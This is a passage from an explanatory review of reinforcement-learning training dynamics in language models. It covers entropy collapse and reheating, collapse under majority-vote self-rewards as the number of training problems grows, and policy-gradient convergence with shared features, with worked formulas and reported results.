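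Of these interventions, SCOPE-RL provides the best evidence that a policy can keep finding correct answers if training protects its entropy. Its pass@32 results are consistent with preventing preference lock-in. But unlike Yu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues didn't count distinct solution methods, so it isn't clear how many survived.

### Reheating a collapsed policy

All the methods so far act before entropy collapses or while it is falling. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead let it collapse and then try to restore it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, until average token entropy was below 0.08. They then trained each model to imitate its own output distribution at a temperature of 1.2. Within 15 steps of this training, entropy rose above 0.12, and they resumed DAPO.

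For a choice between two tokens, reheating gives the same push towards equal probability as the one calculated for SCOPE-RL, but applies it to every answer, correct or wrong. Accuracy nevertheless stayed about the same during reheating.

The table shows results after further reinforcement learning, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. In the comparison with hotter sampling, the researchers resumed training from the unmodified collapsed policy and raised only the sampling temperature, to 1.2.

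| Training | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@8 | 8B accuracy | 8B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 29.4% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.6% |
| DAPO with hotter sampling after the collapse | 30.9% | 44.7% | 35.9% | 52.7% |
| DAPO with a reheated policy | 31.5% | 46.1% | 36.6% | 54.7% |

Hotter sampling alone provided about 70% of the gain in accuracy. For the 8B model, reheating's advantage over plain DAPO in pass@8 amounts to three more AIME problems out of 90, 11 more out of 200 from a harder set and one more out of 500 from an easier one. The paper reports no repeated training runs. It also says in one place that the DAPO baseline stops training at the collapse and in another that it continues, so longer training may account for part of reheating's advantage. This uncertainty about training length doesn't affect the comparison with hotter sampling.

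If the gain is real, a collapsed policy can still learn, and its low entropy was at least partly reversible. But reheating weakens the policy's current preferences without restoring the ones it had before training. Raising the temperature to 1.2 turns odds of 99 to 1 into 46 to 1, which makes the less likely token about twice as common. Odds of a million to one become 100,000 to one, so a token that has almost disappeared is still almost never sampled. The ranking of the tokens also stays the same.

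The policy started to explore different routes after entropy jumped. On average, a sampled answer first departed from the model's most likely answer at about token 50, compared with about token 57 before the jump. Because each token affects all the later ones, an earlier departure can lead to a different solution. Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the new routes included correct methods that the policy had abandoned.

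Their mathematics tests would have missed many of these because, at each position, they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. Any token with a probability above 70% was therefore always chosen, and an answer that began with a rare token could never appear.

Reheating can also raise entropy too far. When the researchers continued it on a collapsed 8B model, entropy stayed below 0.15 for about 16 steps and then climbed to 2.5 by step 31. On a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, entropy rose above 7. Reheating uses no reward to distinguish useful alternatives from useless ones, so someone has to stop it in time and use reinforcement learning to select the useful ones.

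Another experiment weakly suggests that lost ability can return. After reinforcement learning on programming problems, a model's pass@8 on the HumanEval benchmark had fallen from 94.5% to 93.3%. It returned to 94.5% with reheating and further training, but the difference is only two of the benchmark's 164 problems.

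## Majority-vote rewards and problems that share parameters

Most of the bandit results so far assume that options are independent, so training on one prompt doesn't affect another, and that the reward doesn't depend on the policy. The first assumption fails in a language model because all answers come from the same parameters. In label-free training, the reward also depends on the policy, because the model's own answers determine it.

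### A reward that depends on the policy

In label-free training, the model answers each problem several times. Answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that agreement with the majority can be a useful signal when there is no answer key, because a majority answer tends to be more accurate than a single answer. These rewards can change as the model's answers change. Rewards also change when developers retrain a reward model between rounds, but people's judgements drive that change.

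Majority-vote rewards can also stop tracking correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen2.5-3B model trained with them on science problems ended up answering 0 to unrelated questions. On one question, its reasoning reached the correct mass of sucrose, 68.4 g, but its final answer was still 0. It received the full reward because all of its sampled answers agreed.

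To see what this reward does to a single problem, suppose that there are only two possible final answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability p. Let z be the log odds of A. The model draws three answers per update. A rewarded A raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded B lowers it in proportion to p. An A gets the reward unless both of the other answers are B, which has probability (1 − p)², and a B gets it unless both others are A. The average change in z, divided by the step size η, is therefore

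p(1 − p)·[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p·[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This drift is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, regardless of whether A is correct. On average, a single problem sharpens towards its initial majority answer, which locks in an error if that answer is wrong. Sampling noise can reverse the direction, mainly when the problem starts near an even split. At p = 0.6, B still wins 35% of the majority votes.

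*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that the majority answer's share approaches 1 exponentially fast. That rate requires every update to reach the KL-penalised optimum for the current vote, which multiplies the majority answer's odds by exp(1/β). With small gradient steps, the drift above is slower, and the other answer's probability shrinks like 1/t.

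In an experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using the model's confidence in its own answers as the reward. Training changed whether its most likely answer was correct on only three problems, from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

Exploration can keep the model from committing to one answer to a problem, but it doesn't correct the majority vote. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove for a single problem that exploration terms that treat all answers alike never change the order of the answers' probabilities. They also find that preventing commitment takes less exploration early on. In a version with ten possible answers, the strength needed rises from 0.1 when all ten are equally likely to 0.28 once the leading answer has half the probability.

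One experiment tested a bonus for rare answers by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps, at most 2% of the counted problems had collapsed onto one answer with the bonus, compared with 66% to 79% without it. The bonus kept correct answers available but did not make them the most likely ones. Pass@32 was 71% with the bonus and 56% without it, while pass@1 was 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it.

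### Why more problems can be worse

Sharpening each problem separately doesn't explain why a model would give unrelated problems the same answer, or why, as He and colleagues found, the number of training problems matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on sets of 32 to 16,384 mathematics problems, always for 600 steps with batches of 32. Training on up to 128 problems was stable. With 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising while its agreement with the true answers fell. They repeated the smaller settings with three random seeds, and the runs with 32 problems never collapsed while those with 512 always did.

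He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems causes local overfitting, which leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32.

Ding (2026), in the preprint *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a more specific mechanism. There are N problems with two possible answers each, and the log odds for problem i are

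z_i = u_i + λ·v.

Here u_i is the problem's own preference, v is a bias that all problems share, and λ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Write F(z) for the drift p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Each problem supplies only 1/N of the training data, so its own preference moves by η·F(z_i)/N per step on average. The shared bias collects the signal from all the problems. Together, these effects change z_i by

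(η/N)·F(z_i) + η·λ²·(average of F over all problems).

The problem's own term shrinks as N grows, but the shared term doesn't.

If half of the problems lean towards A and the other half lean equally strongly towards B, their drifts cancel and the shared bias stays at zero. But a small accidental shift can grow. Suppose the log odds are 0.5 and −0.5, so the model gives the favoured answer to each problem 62% of the time, and noise moves them to 0.6 and −0.4. The drifts are then 0.067 and −0.047. Their average is positive, so the log odds for all the problems move further in the same direction.

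When the log odds are 2 and −2, so that the preferred answer to each problem has a probability of 88%, the same shift gives drifts of 0.076 and −0.084. The average is now negative and pushes the problems back. The drift grows with confidence until the log odds reach about 1.32, where the preferred answer has a probability of 79%, and then shrinks. Ding calls the range of log odds between about −1.32 and 1.32 the unstable window.

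### A race between two processes

While the problems are in the window, a shared shift grows. Meanwhile, each problem becomes more confident and eventually leaves the window, after which the shift shrinks. If a is the size of the log odds, a grows at the rate η·F(a)/N, and the shift grows in proportion to its own size at the rate η·λ²·F′(a), where F′ is the slope of F. Dividing one rate by the other and adding up the growth until the problems leave the window gives

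log(total growth of the shift) = λ²·N·log(0.096/F(a)),

where a is now the starting value and 0.096 is the drift at the edge of the window.

For a = 0.5, F(a) is 0.058 and the last logarithm is 0.514. At λ = 0.1, the shift grows 1.9-fold with 128 problems, 14-fold with 512 and about 37,000-fold with 2,048. Each problem sharpens more slowly when there are more of them, so the shared bias has longer to grow.

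How much growth it takes to flip the problems on the losing side depends on how large the accidental shift is to begin with. In Ding's simulations, the transition came when the logarithm of the growth reached about 2.6, which is a 13-fold increase. The critical number of problems is then

2.6/(0.514·λ²) ≈ 5.1/λ²,

or about 506 at λ = 0.1.

The simulations included random sampling, voting and batches of problems, and 80% of the initial majorities were correct. At λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the fitted critical number of problems was 536. Accuracy stayed near 80% well below this number. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer, so the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%. Near the critical number, runs that differed only in their sampling noise ended differently, and the outcome was usually clear within the first 100 passes through the problems. Raising λ from 0.035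 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, a slightly larger drop than the formula predicts. The critical number was almost the same for GRPO with three samples as for the simpler update, but about nine times as high with the Adam optimiser.

The threshold of 506 falls between the 128 and 512 problems in He and colleagues' experiment, but this does not test the theory, because the threshold depends on setting λ to 0.1 and Ding did not measure λ in a pretrained language model. With the other settings unchanged, any λ between about 0.10 and 0.20 would put the threshold in that range. The general pattern does fit the theory. Over 600 steps with batches of 32, a model trains on each problem 600 times if there are 32 problems, but only about 38 times if there are 512. Its answers to problems in the small set therefore have much more opportunity to become confident before a shared bias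 takes over.

### Early confidence as protection

The critical number rises steeply with initial confidence. The table uses λ = 0.1.

| Initial probability of the preferred answer | Critical number from the formula | Critical number in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 158 | 189 |
| 62% | 506 | 536 |
| 75% | 10,100 | 8,740 |
| 80% or more | None | No collapse in any run |

This reverses the pattern in the bandit cases, where committing early risks locking in a mistake. Here, staying undecided gives the shared bias time to grow. Ding ran simulations with initial probabilities of 80% to 88%, and couplings and numbers of problems far beyond the threshold for less confident models. No problem's answer changed, even in runs ten times as long as usual. Accuracy stayed at exactly 80%, so early confidence preserved the wrong majorities as well as the correct ones.

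Lowering the step size hardly helps, because it slows both processes equally. The step size therefore cancels out of the growth formula, apart from its effect on the noise. Less noise makes the accidental shift smaller, but the critical number of problems depends only on the logarithm of that shift. When Ding reduced noise by increasing the batch size from 8 to 128, the critical number rose only from 355 to 765. Larger votes helped somewhat more because they narrow the unstable window. With GRPO, going from 3 to 16 samples per problem raised the critical number from 548 to 1,557.

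A different kind of schedule might work better. Ding suggests training first on problems the model is already confident about, or on small groups of problems in turn, but has not tested either. Including some confident problems among the others does not remove the danger of collapse. In a simulated set where 70% of the problems started at 88% and the rest at 57%, training still collapsed when the set had more than about 14,700 problems.

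### When sharing helps

Shared parameters can also spread improvements, because evidence about one answer can inform others. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six problems for which its confidence usually favoured a wrong answer. In each case, its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to correct.

A larger test used 32 training problems on which the model's initial majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, the model had locked in its errors, and the votes on these problems were never correct. But it still learned something useful from them, because its accuracy improved on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

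*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of votes share a component. The effects of wrong votes partly cancel in the average update if the votes push the parameters in unrelated directions, but add up if they all push towards the same answer.

Ding's theory also includes a helpful form of sharing, in which making one problem more confident in its own answer does the same for the others. This speeds up sharpening and shortens the time in the unstable window. With strength μ, the critical number becomes

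1 / (0.514·λ²/2.6 − μ²).

At λ = 0.1, a μ of 0.03 raises the critical number from about 506 to about 930. Above μ = 0.044, the formula gives no critical number, because adding problems speeds up the sharpening enough to protect them. In the simulations, no run with μ of 0.05 or more collapsed, even with 32,768 problems.

### Tests on a small Transformer

A real network has many shared directions, and they change during training. Ding therefore trained small Transformers, the type of network that language models use, to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, the networks continued with majority-vote rewards alone. Ding ran this experiment 924 times, using 16 to 2,048 training problems.

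One version of the network could not develop a shared bias. It computed its output for the six digits, then subtracted its output with the two halves swapped, so any constant preference for one answer cancelled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong adjustable bias to the same network, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause the failure. The subtraction also builds in the fact that swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer, but the network kept the subtraction when the bias was added.

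The ordinary network behaved much as the theory suggests. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3, which made the network less certain, increased the number of collapses from 29 to 37 out of 42.

The numerical predictions were much less successful. Ding measured each network's couplings and initial confidence before majority-vote training and used them to simulate the outcome. In 71% of the 154 combinations of network settings and number of problems, the simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse. Always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. The simulation was better at ranking runs by risk, but its average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, whereas 71% of runs collapsed.

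Early confidence also protected only partly against collapse. The theory predicted almost no growth in a shared bias for the most confident ordinary network, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. In some networks, the helpful form of sharing weakened quickly during training. In one, its measured strength relative to the problem-specific part fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. The couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, so this weakening doesn't explain their unexpected collapses.

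Ding also tried to prevent collapse with a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. Seven of eight runs without the bonus ended with nearly all problems getting the same answer, compared with none of 24 runs with a large enough bonus. But accuracy still fell to about 50%, because the networks learned an arbitrary rule that gave both answers equally often. In the simple model, the same bonus preserved accuracy because there was only one shared direction to control.

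Hwang and Hwang trained a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, rewarding agreement among its answers. All the questions shared one small set of trainable parameters, and the model settled on the same letter for most of them. This fits the idea of a common bias, but the experiment did not vary the number of questions, so it could not detect a threshold.

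Tying the votes to more varied inputs may help. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three Qwen models trained on their own majority answers to mathematics problems, and the accuracy of those answers fell sharply. It stayed stable when the training also used rephrased versions of the problems. However, a model biased towards one answer for every question would favour that answer on the rephrased versions too, so agreement between versions cannot by itself rule out this kind of collapse.

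### Sharing when the rewards are correct

Shared parameters can also spread lock-in when a reliable checker supplies the rewards. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, argue that the narrowing caused by selection bias in finite batches spreads to prompts with related meanings. Lock-in on one prompt could then make the model lose a useful method on another. As Ding notes, their analysis covers one update and a pair of prompts, so it doesn't show how the effect builds up across a training set.

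Sharing can even prevent a policy from finding the best arm of a single bandit. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, study arms that have fixed lists of numbers, called features, instead of separate logits. With two features, an arm's logit is θ₁ times its first feature plus θ₂ times its second. Training changes only θ₁ and θ₂, so every update affects several arms. Two of their examples differ only in which features belong to the arms with rewards of 8 and 7:

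| Reward | Features, example 1 | Features, example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 8 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 7 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 6 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

With exact gradients and a suitable step size, the policy in example 1 reaches the best arm from any starting point. In example 2, an unfavourable start can cause error lock-in even without noise, leaving the policy stuck on the arm with reward 8. If it starts at θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 3, it initially chooses that arm 91% of the time and the best arm 0.01% of the time, for an average reward of 7.86. To favour the best arm over this one, θ₂ would have to become negative. But when θ₂ is zero, the average reward is at most 7.66, whatever θ₁ is. Small exact gradient steps never reduce the average reward, so θ₂ can't become negative.

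The difference is related to whether the features can rank the arms in order of reward. In example 1, setting both θ₁ and θ₂ to −1 gives logits of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which match the order of the rewards. No values of θ₁ and θ₂ produce the correct order in example 2. The features approximate the actual rewards about equally poorly in both examples, so the size of that error doesn't determine whether learning succeeds.

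A policy can still settle on the wrong arm even when its features allow it to rank the arms correctly. In another example, three arms with rewards of 12, 8 and 4 have features (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1), which can reproduce the rewards exactly. If the policy starts with a very low probability on the best arm, it can settle on the middle one. Learning to avoid the worst arm raises θ₂, which makes the best arm even less likely. Each unit increase in θ₂ divides the worst arm's odds against the middle arm by e⁴ and the best arm's by e⁵.

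Lin and colleagues prove that the earlier guarantee for separate logits also holds for features that meet their conditions: with fresh noise and no ties, the policy converges to the best arm at any constant step size.
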